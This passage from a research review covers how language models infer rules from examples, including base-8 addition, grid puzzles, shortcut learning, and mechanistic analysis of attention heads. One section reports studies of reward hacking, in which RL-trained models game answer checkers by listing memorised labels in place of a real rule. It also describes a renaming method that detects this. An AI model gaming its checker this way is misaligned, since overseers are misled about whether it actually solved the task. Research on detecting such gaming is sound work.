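Some of those failures will have been slips, but if every error were an independent slip with the same probability, the model would have solved all ten grids in only about 1% of puzzles. It evidently solved some kinds of puzzle reliably and others only occasionally, as would happen if some of its rules were partly right. The researchers also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles. When they raised the number of training examples per puzzle from three to 24, the share it solved completely rose from 2%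 to 58.3%. This suggests that three examples had often left it with a partial rule.

### Recovering a rule from wrong answers

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong rules without asking anyone to state them. For each wrong answer to a grid puzzle, they gave a language model the correct program and had it propose small edits. They then ran each edited program and kept it only if it produced the same wrong answer. The equivalent in base 8 would be to infer the rule "add 22" from the answer 60+16=98.

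The method reproduced about half of the human errors it was tried on, and between 51.5% and 62.8% of the errors made by two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. LeGris and colleagues then checked the recovered programs against the examples in each puzzle. Errors by Qwen3.5-27B, the more accurate model, more often matched a rule with some support in the examples. Of its recovered programs, 40.0% fitted some of the examples and 6.7% fitted all of them, compared with 20.2% and 3.0% for GPT-OSS-120B on its lowest reasoning setting.

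The recovered programs also tended to be shorter than the correct ones, even after the researchers allowed for the method's bias towards short programs. This fits the preference for simple rules described earlier. But the search starts from the correct program, so it can only find wrong rules that resemble the right one. Several programs also often reproduce the same wrong answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which of them, if any, the solver followed.

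### Models that list answers instead of finding a rule

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, a program that rewards the answers it accepts. If the program only tests whether a rule gives the right answer for each example, it will also accept a list of those answers in place of a rule.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) looked for this behaviour in logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Some models instead wrote that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a rule that a train is eastbound if it contains one of several individually named cars.

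To detect such lists, the researchers check each answer against the original puzzle and a copy in which every train and car has a new name but colours and other properties stay the same. A rule about red cars works in both versions, but a list of names fails in the renamed one. The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it works only in the original. The model answers once, so random variation between attempts cannot affect the comparison.

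Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty, with 250 in each. Solved puzzles are those where the rule also worked after the renaming:

| Model | Solved, hardest tier | Shortcuts, hardest tier | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
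| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 nano found a real rule for only 3% of the hardest puzzles, but a checker that used only the original labels would have marked about 77% as solved, far more than for GPT-5. Shortcuts also increased with more reasoning. GPT-5 mini produced none at low effort and 83 at high effort, although it also solved many more puzzles properly at high effort.

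Helff and colleagues attributed the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with checkers. None of the eight models they classed as trained without it produced shortcuts. But neither did two of the three OLMo models trained with it, so this training doesn't always cause them. For OpenAI's models, they also had to assume which training method the company had used.

Their training experiment is better evidence of a cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train puzzles, one with a checker that used the original names and the other with a checker that renamed everything. With the original names, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250 of 500. After that, the reward kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With renaming, no gap appeared. They ran each version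 only once, on one type of puzzle, but the two runs differed only in the checker.

Developers may be unable to spot the problem from the training data. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that rising rewards can hide a growing share of false passes, and that the complete record of prompts, responses and checker verdicts does not show which passes are false. To detect them, developers need another source of information about what is correct, such as the renamed puzzles.

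Renaming exposes lists, but not every wrong rule. If every eastbound train in a puzzle has a red car and a short car, and no westbound train has either, a rule about either property passes both checks. Similarly, "always add 22" is a general rule, not a list, so exposing it requires testing new sums for which it gives the wrong base-8 answer.

Changing the notation can still reveal that a model depends on irrelevant details. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits that represent colours in grid puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves each puzzle the same but removes the numerical order of the colours. On ARC-AGI-1, a well-known set of such puzzles, GPT-5.2 scored 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs with digits, and 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. They took the drop as a sign that the model had overfitted to the digits.

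### Whether models follow the rules they state

These results show how good a stated rule is, but a model may state one rule and answer by another. Some evidence suggests that the stated rule and the answer usually agree. Beger and colleagues compared the models' rules with their grids in the text version of ConceptARC and found that the rule correctly described the grid in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that models that state more accurate rules also give more accurate answers.

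Neither finding is conclusive, because a model that writes a rule and a grid in the same response can make one match the other, and many different rules can produce the same grid. Good rules and good answers could also occur together only because stronger models are better at both.

Cheng and colleagues' figures allow a more direct comparison, because the same models wrote programs and gave answers from the same kind of examples. GPT-4's base-8 program was right on every test sum, while its direct answers were right on only 25.5%. Mistakes in applying the rule cannot explain the whole gap, since GPT-4 got 57.6% right when the prompt gave it the base along with the examples. Claude 3's base-8 program, in contrast, got every sum wrong, but 26.9% of its direct answers were right, so it cannot have been following that program when it gave those correct answers.

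An older paper, *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), trained GPT-3 to sort text by simple rules, such as whether it contained the word "lizard". GPT-3 sorted at least 95% of the texts correctly on ten such tasks. But when it had to state its rule, none of its answers for 200 rules came close to describing how it sorted the texts. GPT-3 is very weak by current standards, and its training had rewarded only the sorting.

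A model may also have no general rule to report. *MIRAGE* (2024) found that models could answer new questions correctly without having found the right rule, by relying on similar examples. A model that had seen the base-8 sum 25+16=43 could correctly answer 26+16 by adding 1 to get 44. This method becomes less reliable as the new sum gets further from the examples. For 25+12, subtracting 4 from 43 gives 39, but the correct answer is 37.

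*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people in a text adventure with hidden rules. For example, the weapon that defeats a guardian depends on the guardian's class and role. Players were scored on completing the quest efficiently and on stating the hidden rule. On average, people beat the strongest model by 13% on the quests and by 30% on stating the rules. Models may therefore act on patterns they cannot put into words, although they may also just be worse at explaining themselves.

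*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) tests whether people and vision-language models, which take images as well as text, follow their own rules. Each first gives a threshold for how much of an object must be recoloured before it counts as the new colour, and then labels partly recoloured objects. People followed their thresholds, but the models did not.

Some mismatches may arise because a model finds different rules on different attempts. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rules fell into the same class all three times for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles. A program from one attempt and an answer from another could therefore disagree even if the model followed the rule it had found each time.

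A stricter test would ask the model for its rule and then give it several diagnostic items in the same conversation. A model that gives the rule "always add 22", for instance, should answer 98 to 60+16 and 63 to 25+16. Matching answers would show that the rule predicts the model's behaviour, but showing how the model computes them would require evidence from inside the network.

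## Controlled experiments on which rule a model picks up

A researcher can test which rule a model is following, without asking it, by arranging the examples or the training data so that the intended rule and the shortcut lead to different answers, and then seeing which answer the model gives.

### Prompts that fit more than one rule

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) includes a very small experiment of this kind. The prompt gave two altered subtractions, 33−27=60 and 11−9=20, and asked for 15−8. If the minus sign means "add", the answer is 23. If it means "subtract, then multiply by ten", the answer is 70. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered 23, while GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 70. Both rules fit the examples, so neither answer is wrong. The result shows only that models can resolve the same ambiguity differently, since one question is not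 enough to establish a stable preference.

An earlier study, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), looked for such preferences in GPT-3. Its prompts contained labelled texts in which two features, such as sentiment and punctuation, predicted the labels equally well. GPT-3 had a strong bias towards sentiment. Adding an instruction or choosing more meaningful labels could often shift a preference, but strong ones were hard to overcome. A language model's preference for adding in base 10 is presumably among its strongest.

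When two rules fit the examples equally well, choosing either one is not a mistake. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that have one right answer but also an easy wrong one. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words. In one, "small" adds -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt then shows three of the four combinations: "small one" gives gib-il-um, "small many" gives vok-il-nak, and "big one" gives zud-or-um. The model must complete "big many wug". Combining the endings for "big" and "many" gives the right answer, wug-or-nak, but copying the endings from the closest example, "big one", gives wug-or-um. The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model cannot have memorised them.

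The researchers tested 17 models and compared the probabilities each gave to the two forms. Six models put at least 70% of the combined probability on the copied form, eight put at most 30% on it, and three were in between. Size did not determine a model's group. Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the endings.

Yang and colleagues tested which part of the prompt controlled the answer by preventing the models from using selected parts. In the Pythia models that copied, blocking the -um of the closest example changed the balance between the two forms about twice as much as blocking the requested word "many". In the models that combined the endings, blocking "many" had several times the effect of blocking -um.

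In copies of OLMo-2-7B saved early in training, the closest example influenced the answer more than the requested word did. The requested word became the stronger influence somewhere between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training text. But the model did not beat chance at picking the right form from four options until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not reliably write the form unaided until about 3.6 trillion. A model can therefore stop relying on a shortcut long before it learns the real rule, and its accuracy will not reveal the change.

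Further training experiments with small models support this. When the researchers penalised ten attention heads for attending to the ending to be copied, the heads almost stopped attending to it, yet the model still never wrote the right form. Training on an extra billion tokens of text containing ordinary definitions did not help either. Training on artificial documents that defined endings and then required the model to produce them did work. Training on real documents rewritten to define new labels helped a model follow prompts that gave labels new meanings, but did not help with the word-ending task. If base-8 arithmetic behaves similarly, practice with other changed rules may not carry over to it.

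### How many examples rule out a shortcut

The chance that a prompt is ambiguous depends on how often the rival rules agree. *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) works this out for randomly chosen examples. A rival rule causes trouble only if it agrees with the true rule on all the examples and disagrees on the test question. If there are *m* possible inputs and the rules disagree on *d* of them, the probability of this for *n* examples is approximately

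(*d*/*m*) × (1 − *d*/*m*)ⁿ

Adding up this probability for all the rivals gives an upper limit on the risk that the examples don't determine the answer. The limit was close to zero for the functions in that study.

Some wrong rules for base-8 addition are harder to rule out. These figures are original calculations for the 2,380 two-digit sums with at least one carry. "Always add 22" is right for 40% of them, so it fits four random examples only 2.6% of the time and eight examples less than 0.1% of the time. The rule that corrects each column but ignores incoming carries is right for 93%, so it fits eight random examples 56% of the time.

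A theoretical result in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* fits this pattern. Under its assumptions, the part of a model's error that comes from not knowing the task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, at a rate set by the alternative that is hardest to distinguish from the true task. Extra random examples therefore quickly eliminate crude shortcuts but leave nearly correct ones, which random test questions also seldom expose.

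### Up to 100 examples on nine tasks

Most of the prompts described so far contain only a few examples. To test the effect of adding more, de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, gave four models between 0 and 100 examples of each of nine tasks. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, and each made 1.89 million predictions. Eight of the tasks had yes-or-no answers, with equal numbers of each in the test sets, so guessing would score about 50%. De Wynter also mislabelled 5% of the items at random, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95%.

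The table gives the models' average accuracy with the best prompt for each task. For five of the tasks, de Wynter also trained conventional methods, such as decision trees and small neural networks.

| Task | Models, best prompt | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 87% |
| Does a path visit every point of a graph once? | 89% | not tested |
| Is a vending machine's stated final balance right? | 81% | 84% |
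| Does a binary string have an even number of zeros? | 80% | 95% |
| Do these moves connect two parts of a maze path? | 77% | not tested |
| Do these operations on a stack of symbols give the stated result? | 73% | 72% |
| Do these moves lead through a maze? | 63% | not tested |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 61% | 72% |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 16% | not tested |

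The two vending-machine tasks use the same operations, but the models were far better at checking a balance than at calculating one. Part of that difference comes from guessing, which is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never on a calculation. The conventional methods had an advantage because they trained on 2,000 examples, while the models saw at most 100.

Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples and was usually highest with 50 or 100. The phrasing of the instructions mattered less as the number of examples grew. When de Wynter replaced the task description with random words, the models did about as well as with the real description, provided they had enough examples. A good score on a prompt that both states a rule and gives many examples of it may therefore depend little on the stated rule.

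De Wynter also drew test questions from distributions increasingly different from that of the examples, and accuracy fell on average as the difference grew. Chain-of-thought prompts gave the best results on four tasks, but they also had the steepest average decline, nearly three times that of any other kind of prompt. The decline varied a good deal between tasks. De Wynter concluded that in-context learning is a real but fragile form of learning that relies more on statistical regularities in the prompt than on the relations that define the task.

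That conclusion is consistent with shortcut learning, but the experiment can't confirm it. De Wynter did not list rival rules or choose questions that would distinguish them, and for some tasks the shifted questions may simply have been harder. In the maze tasks, for example, the shift could involve the size of the maze. The study also left out reasoning models, which De Wynter expected to do better but still be inconsistent across tasks and sensitive to changes in distribution.

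### Training data with a block of sums removed

A model draws on its training as well as the prompt, and researchers usually don't know which similar problems it saw in training. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) therefore controlled the training problems. They reasoned that removing sums close to the test question from the training data should make a model fail if it relies on similar cases, but not if it has learned the rules of addition.

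The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They held back 441 of the 10,000 possible sums, those in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. They did the same for four other tasks: base-9 addition, addition in which the total starts again from 0 at 113, the formula *a* + 2*b* + 3, and a word problem about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits.

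When the researchers held back a random 30% of the problems, the model got all of them right in all five tasks. With a block missing, it still trained on over 95% of the problems, but inside the block it was accurate only near the edges. It failed in the middle, which Hu and colleagues called a "hole". The hole disappeared when the block was only 10 wide, so that every missing sum had close neighbours in the training data. The larger models Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 also had holes.

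With equal training in base 9 and base 10, GPT-2 learned both perfectly from a random selection of sums. When a block of sums was left out of training, it failed on that block in both bases. So base 9 is not inherently much harder than base 10 for this kind of network to learn, at least with two-digit numbers.

Hu and colleagues then trained the model to write out the addition column by column. This changed which sums the model got wrong. It could now solve 42+43, which needs no carry, but not 47+48, which needs the step 4+4+1 in the left-hand column. That step appeared nowhere in the training data. The researchers concluded that the model was still reproducing steps it had seen.

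This last result seems weaker evidence than the original holes. A model that adds column by column needs to know the result of every possible column, and the missing block removed some of them. The model could have failed on 47+48 because its addition table had a gap, even if its procedure was correct. A person would fill the gap by working out 8+1, so the model did lack something, but not necessarily the rule for carrying.

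Hu and colleagues addressed the problem by putting the rule into the prompt. In rule-following fine-tuning, the input includes a short Python program for column addition, and the model learns to quote each line as it applies it and write down every variable's new value. After training on only 100 examples with numbers of one to five digits, GPT-3.5 got over 95% of 12-digit sums right. Llama-2-7B, with a much larger training set, reached 91.1% on nine-digit sums, compared with less than 40% when trained on written-out columns without the program.

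The models always chose the right line of the program, and the remaining errors came from carrying it out wrongly, for instance by removing two digits from a list instead of one. Their success depended on being given the rule and writing out their working at length, so it does not show that they could infer the rule from sums or apply it without writing anything down.

All these models are now several generations old, but later studies have built on this work. *Beyond Single-Task* (2025) extended the training to 88 tasks and found that the ability to follow rules transferred to new tasks. The trained models did better on inputs longer than those they had trained on, and followed a new rule better after a single example. *Reasoning is Periodicity?* (2025) reused the missing-block test to evaluate a modified transformer.

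### Ordinary addition with a one-digit lookahead

Language models seem to use a partial rule even on a familiar task, base-10 addition. A model that answers without writing out its working has to predict any carry into the first digit. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that three models predicted this carry from the next column alone.

A solver can find the first digit of 147+293 by looking only at the hundreds and tens. The hundreds digits add up to 3, and the tens digits add up to 13, which carries 1, so the first digit is 4. In 147+255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do. A solver who looks only at the hundreds and tens has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4. The units digits add up to 12, so they do carry, and the answer is 402.

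Adding more numbers makes the problem worse, because the carries can be larger. In 186+261+198+256, the hundreds digits add up to 6 and the tens digits to 28. The units digits of four numbers can produce a carry of 0 to 3, so the tens column can total 28 to 31. The carry into the hundreds is therefore 2 or 3, and the first digit of the answer is 8 or 9. The units add up to 21, so they carry 2, which brings the tens to 30 and makes the answer 901.

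Baeumel and colleagues calculated that a solver with this limitation would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time when adding two numbers and 88% when adding four. With two numbers, Gemma-7B scored between 97% and 98%, and Mistral-7B between 95% and 97%. Both models' accuracy fell roughly as predicted with more numbers to add.

The match is less exact than it looks, because the prediction treats every column total as equally likely. Two random digits add up to 9 a tenth of the time, more often than to any other number, and guessing the carry in those cases would give an accuracy of 95%, not 97.4%. With four random numbers, the tens column leaves the carry uncertain 30% of the time, which gives 85%. So Gemma's score with two numbers is a little too high for a solver that never looks beyond one column. Gemma may sometimes look further, or guess better than chance.

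Baeumel and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly and found better support for it. They wrote five sets of 100 sums with different patterns of carries. Gemma and Mistral had particular trouble with the first digit of the answer in the two sets where the tens digits added up to 9, both with a carry from the ones column (246+155=401) and without one (256+142=398). They did well on the other three sets, including the one in which the tens column produced a carry by itself. This may also explain why, as mentioned earlier, a model's accuracy was lowest on sums that look as if they will produce a long chain of carries but don't.

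Llama-3-8B writes three digits at a time, so the experiment used six-digit numbers. In 111,382+111,634=223,016, the last digit of the first group depends on a carry that starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds column, where the digits add up to 9. The model's accuracy on that digit dropped sharply on such sums. The experiments did not cover larger models. A model that writes out its working does not need to look ahead for carries.

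In base 8, the uncertain column total is 7 instead of 9, as in 35+46=103. A model that looks only one column ahead should therefore make errors on such sums even if it is using base 8. A model that still uses the base-10 rule might instead treat 9 as the uncertain total, although a total of 9 always carries in base 8. The two models would fail on different sums, but none of these experiments tested for this difference.

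Models therefore also rely on partial rules for familiar arithmetic, at least when they are this size and answer immediately. Some research on models' internal workings, summarised in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), also attributes ordinary arithmetic to collections of heuristics rather than one coherent algorithm. The main difference from base 8 may be that the partial rules for ordinary arithmetic are more accurate. Looking one column ahead gives the right first digit in about 95% of ordinary two-number sums, while "always add 22" is right for 40% of base-8 sums with a carry.

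The same weakness appears in other problems that models solve without writing out the steps. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) found that models learned to solve such problems accurately, even ones unlike those in training, only if the training problems all followed a fixed pattern. When the pattern varied, the models tended to overfit one version of it and failed to generalise. The study reports the same limitation in leading language models of the time.

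### Shortcuts in small networks trained from scratch

Small networks trained from scratch also pick up shortcuts, even though they lack the earlier training that gives large language models tendencies nobody can fully trace.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a two-layer transformer to work out a task from examples. Each of the three tasks assigned labels to the same 64 kinds of item in a different random way. A prompt showed four items with their labels under one task, followed by a new item to label. The new item never appeared among the examples, so the network could not copy the answer and had to work out which task applied to label the item reliably.

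The network went through three stages. At first it ignored the examples and got 30% to 40% right, about the same as guessing among three tasks. Then it began using the labels in the examples, but not the items they belonged to, and its accuracy jumped to around 75%. Finally it learned to connect each item with its label and reached 100%.

It may seem odd that labels without their items are any use. Minegishi and colleagues explained it with a simpler version that has two tasks, each of which uses every label exactly once. The new item then has two possible labels. If one of them already appears in the examples, it belongs to a different item under the current task, so the other must be the answer. If neither appears, the network has to guess. With *K* kinds of item and four examples, the expected accuracy is

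½ + ½ × 4/(*K* − 1)

which is 79% for eight kinds of item and 56% for 32. Networks that the researchers restricted to this method matched the formula almost perfectly.

Shuffling the labels among the examples exposes the shortcut because it removes the information about which label goes with which item but keeps the same set of labels. Accuracy on shuffled prompts rose when the network entered the second stage. A researcher who saw only a score of 75% might have thought the network had learned most of the task, when it had learned a different method that works most of the time. The stages were harder to see in a network with two attention heads per layer, because its accuracy rose smoothly while the same internal changes took place.

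The training data can determine whether a network needs the real rule. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), small transformers had to find an earlier occurrence of a marker and repeat the symbol that followed it. In some training data, as many irrelevant symbols came before the first marker as between the two markers. The answer was then always in the middle of the sequence, so a network could find it by position without looking for the marker. Networks trained on more varied sequences learned to search for the marker and succeeded on new kinds of sequence. Base-8 sums that all have two-digit answers allow a shortcut for a similar reason.

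Training can also make a model rely too much on the examples in its prompt. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained models on simple rules, such as turning each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0, with varying numbers of examples in the prompt. It then tested them with examples that consistently followed a wrong rule. In tasks where examples had made training easier, models trained with more examples depended on them instead of learning the rule. A language model that sticks to base 10 despite base-8 examples relies too little on its examples. How much a language model relies on them presumably also depends on how it was trained.

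### Collatz steps in 56 number bases

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained small transformers on a harder arithmetic problem, taken from the Collatz sequence, and varied the base in which they wrote the numbers. Starting from an odd number, one multiplies by 3, adds 1 and halves the result, repeating this until the number is even, and then halves it until it is odd again. For example, 27 becomes 41, then 62, then 31. The transformer receives only 27 and has to output 31 without the intermediate steps.

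The researchers trained one network for each base from 2 to 57, with about 300 million examples each. Accuracy varied enormously:

| Base | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16, 24 and 32 | 99.7% |
| 8 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 95–99% |
| 9 | 83% |
| 11 | 37% |
| 3 | 25% |

Each network was almost always right on some classes of input and almost always wrong on the rest. The classes depended on how many times the two operations had to be repeated. The base-11 network, for example, had learned the cases that need one or two rounds of the first operation and a single halving, which make up 37.5% of all inputs. All the networks learned the classes in the same order, but those in less favourable bases learned fewer of them.

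Most of the wrong answers were also predictable. Starting from 13, the first operation gives 20, and two halvings give 10 and then 5. A network that had learned to halve only once would answer 10. In the odd bases, about 70% of wrong answers were too large in this way, by a factor of exactly two, four or eight. Across all the bases, Charton and Narayanan found that in over 90% of failures the network had done the right calculation but repeated its steps the wrong number of times.

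Charton and Narayanan argued that these networks were not using shortcuts, because the classes reflect a deep mathematical property of the problem. This is a fair description of what the networks had learned, but a network that always halves once is still following a rule that works only for some inputs, as is a model that always adds 22. In both cases, the wrong answers show the rule much more clearly than the overall score does.

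The results also complicate comparisons between bases. These networks did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, as GPT-4 did in Wu and colleagues' addition tests. Familiarity cannot explain the difference between the networks, because each had the same amount of practice in its own base. The number of repetitions depends on the last binary digits of the starting number. These can be read directly from the final digits in bases 8, 16 and 32, but depend on all the digits in an odd base.

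Bases 8 and 16 have no comparable advantage in column addition. Hu and colleagues' GPT-2 also learned two-digit addition equally well in bases 9 and 10 when it was trained equally on both. Familiarity therefore remains the more likely explanation for GPT-4's results. For other kinds of arithmetic, an experimenter would need to check whether the base itself makes the problem easier before attributing a difference in accuracy to training.

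## What happens inside the network during base-8 addition

The language model Gemma-2 9B relies on the same few attention heads to convert an ordinary sum into a base-8 one as it does to learn from examples that 1+1=3. Ye and colleagues found this in their study of function induction by swapping parts of the network's internal activity between prompts. Their error counts also show that Gemma-2 seldom converts the sum when it should. On typical two-digit sums, it would do hardly better than a model that ignored the base.

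### Off-by-one addition

In base 8, whether the ordinary base-10 answer needs correcting depends on the digits. Ye and colleagues began with a simpler task, off-by-one addition, in which the correction is always to add 1, so 1+1=3, 2+2=5 and 3+3=7. A model that sticks to ordinary arithmetic answers 6 to the last sum. The prompt contains only solved sums and the question, so the model has to infer the extra 1, and it must answer without showing its working.

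The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion weights: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Phi-4. They used numbers up to 999 and kept the right answer out of the example answers so that a model could not succeed by copying. All six models improved with more examples, and Llama-3 and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples.

Gemma-2 and Mistral did better when the right answer appeared among the examples, so both probably copy the answer when they can. Larger changes were generally harder to learn than a change of 1, although Gemma-2 did well at adding or subtracting 10. Gemma-2 was also usually better with even changes than with odd ones, which should help in base 8, where a carry from the units requires adding 2.

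### Path patching

Gemma-2 has 42 layers with 16 attention heads each, so the extra 1 could depend on any of 672 heads. To narrow them down, Ye and colleagues used path patching, an existing method that compares the network's activity on an ordinary prompt and an altered one:

1. Run the ordinary prompt, "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=", and store the output of every head.
2. Run the altered prompt, "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=".
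3. In the altered run, replace one head's output with the stored one, and let the replacement affect only a chosen destination, such as the final answer or the input to a later head.
4. Check whether the model moves from 7 back towards 6.

If it does, the head helped supply the extra 1. Because the replacement affects only one destination, the method also shows where the head sends its information.

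A single head rarely reverses the answer by itself, so the researchers measured partial effects. They took the network's score for 6 and subtracted its score for 7. These scores, called logits, become probabilities in the network's final step. With *F* for the difference, the effect of a swap is

*r* = (*F* after the swap − *F* on the altered prompt) / (*F* on the altered prompt − *F* on the ordinary prompt)

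An *r* of 0 means the swap had no effect, and −100% means it returned the model fully to ordinary addition. With 16 examples, *F* averaged 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on altered ones. A swap that raised *F* from −1.26 to 0.85 would undo a quarter of the change, so *r* would be −25%.

The search had to count partial effects because the researchers used prompts with only four examples, to save computing time. Gemma-2 answered only 33% of these prompts correctly. In most cases it gave 7 a higher score than usual but didn't answer 7, so there was no 7 to turn back into 6. The researchers used 16 examples in the later tests, where accuracy was 86%.

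### Three groups of attention heads

Ten heads had a direct effect on the answer of more than 2%. Ye and colleagues divided them into two groups by what they attended to, then traced the source of their information and found a third group:

| Group | Heads | Layers | What they attend to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 8 | 29–38 | From each example answer, the "=" just before it | Register that the answer differs from the expected one |
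| Function induction heads | 6 | 25–39 | From the last "=", the answers in the examples | Bring the change to the new sum |
| Consolidation heads | 4 | 40–41 | From the last "=", mainly that "=" itself and the marker that opens the text | Weigh the ordinary answer against the changed one |

In the example "1+1=3", the early layers have computed the expected answer, 2, by the time the network reaches the equals sign. At the next token, 3, the previous-token heads attend to the equals sign and detect the mismatch. At the end of "3+3=", the early layers compute a preliminary answer of 6. The function induction heads then attend to the example answers, retrieve the information that answers are one higher than expected, and apply it to the 6. Finally, the consolidation heads determine whether the output is 6 or 7.

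Function induction is named after induction heads, which earlier research found to be responsible for simple copying. If a text contains the phrase "Llama 0" and "Llama" comes up again, an induction head attends to what followed it last time and makes "0" more likely. Function induction has the same two-step structure, in which one head links a token to the one before it and a later head uses that link. But it transfers a change, "one more than expected", rather than a token, so it can produce an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt.

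Ye and colleagues read off the network's provisional scores after each layer. The ordinary and altered runs began to diverge clearly only after layer 25, which supports the idea that the network first adds as usual and then changes the result.

This account doesn't hold for the function induction head in layer 25. That head can't get the mismatch from any of the eight previous-token heads, because the earliest of them is in layer 29 and information in the network flows only from earlier layers to later ones. Some other component must supply it.

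### Removing the heads, and what each one contributes

To test the function induction heads, the researchers gave Gemma-2 off-by-one prompts with 16 examples and replaced the outputs of all six heads with the outputs those heads produced on ordinary prompts. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing six randomly chosen heads made little difference.

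Setting the six outputs to zero, rather than replacing them with outputs from ordinary prompts, also gave 0% and 100%. Zeroing inserts nothing that might push the model towards ordinary answers and exaggerate the result. Replacing the previous-token heads instead brought back ordinary addition almost completely.

Several heads each contribute part of the "+1". Ye and colleagues took each head's output from off-by-one prompts, added it to a prompt where the model only has to repeat a digit, such as "2=2, 3=", and recorded how the scores of the ten digits changed. If *x* is the digit to be repeated, one head in layer 39 raised the score of *x* + 1, and one in layer 32 raised the scores of all digits above *x*. A head in layer 28 lowered the score of *x* − 1, and one in layer 24 lowered that of *x* itself. These last two were among three weaker heads that had missed the 2% threshold. Together,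 all nine heads made *x* + 1 the highest-scoring digit.

In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Ye and colleagues describe one head as promoting both *x* − 1 and *x* + 1 while suppressing *x*. Such a head moves the answer away from *x*, but other heads must determine whether it moves up or down.

Several of the heads adapt to the size of the change. The layer-25 head has its strongest effect when the examples show a change of 2 in either direction, and it helps with changes of 1 mainly by suppressing *x*. Other heads suppress *x* whatever the change is. With heads like these, a network doesn't need a separate component for every number it might add.

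Together, the consolidation heads promote *x* and suppress *x* + 1, which counteracts the function induction heads. Ye and colleagues say they don't know exactly what the consolidation heads do or why they emerge.

### How complete the explanation is

The three groups contain 18 heads. When Ye and colleagues knocked out all the other heads, *F* on off-by-one prompts was 0.56. The 18 heads therefore accounted for (7.17 − 0.56) / (7.17 + 1.26) = 78.4% of the difference in *F* between ordinary and off-by-one addition. This percentage is called faithfulness.

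That figure overstates how complete the explanation is. A positive *F* means the score for 6 is higher than the score for 7, so on average the 18 heads alone still slightly favoured the ordinary answer. Adding six heads that the first search missed raised faithfulness to 89%, which implies an *F* of about −0.3, just enough to favour 7. Two of those six heads fit none of the three groups. The researchers also saw signs that the layers between the attention heads, which do much of a network's calculation, are important, but did not study them further.

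All three groups also appeared in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, though Mistral's consolidation heads were weaker and less consistent. In each of these models, replacing the function induction heads restored ordinary addition. Llama-2's heads together produced something closer to "+2" than "+1", which may be why it got only 6% of single-digit off-by-one sums right. The pattern is well supported for small models released in 2023 and 2024. Nobody has shown that much larger models work the same way, or that the heads matter when a model can write out its working.

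### Inferring a hidden number to add

In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (2025), Hu, Yin and colleagues examined a task with only one step. They gave Llama-3-8B-instruct five examples in which each output was the input plus the same hidden number *k*, from 1 to 30. For instance, if the examples include 5→8 and 1→4, *k* is 3 and the answer to 2→ is 5. The model answered correctly 87% of the time.

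They looked for heads that could pass on *k* to a prompt without examples. For each value of *k*, they averaged every head's output over many prompts, added a weighted combination of the averages to the prompt without examples, and adjusted the weights to make the model answer correctly. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero. Of the 1,024 heads, 33 kept substantial weights, but most of these seemed to supply only general information, such as that the answer should be a number. When just three heads supplied information about *k*, the model still got 79% of the answers right.

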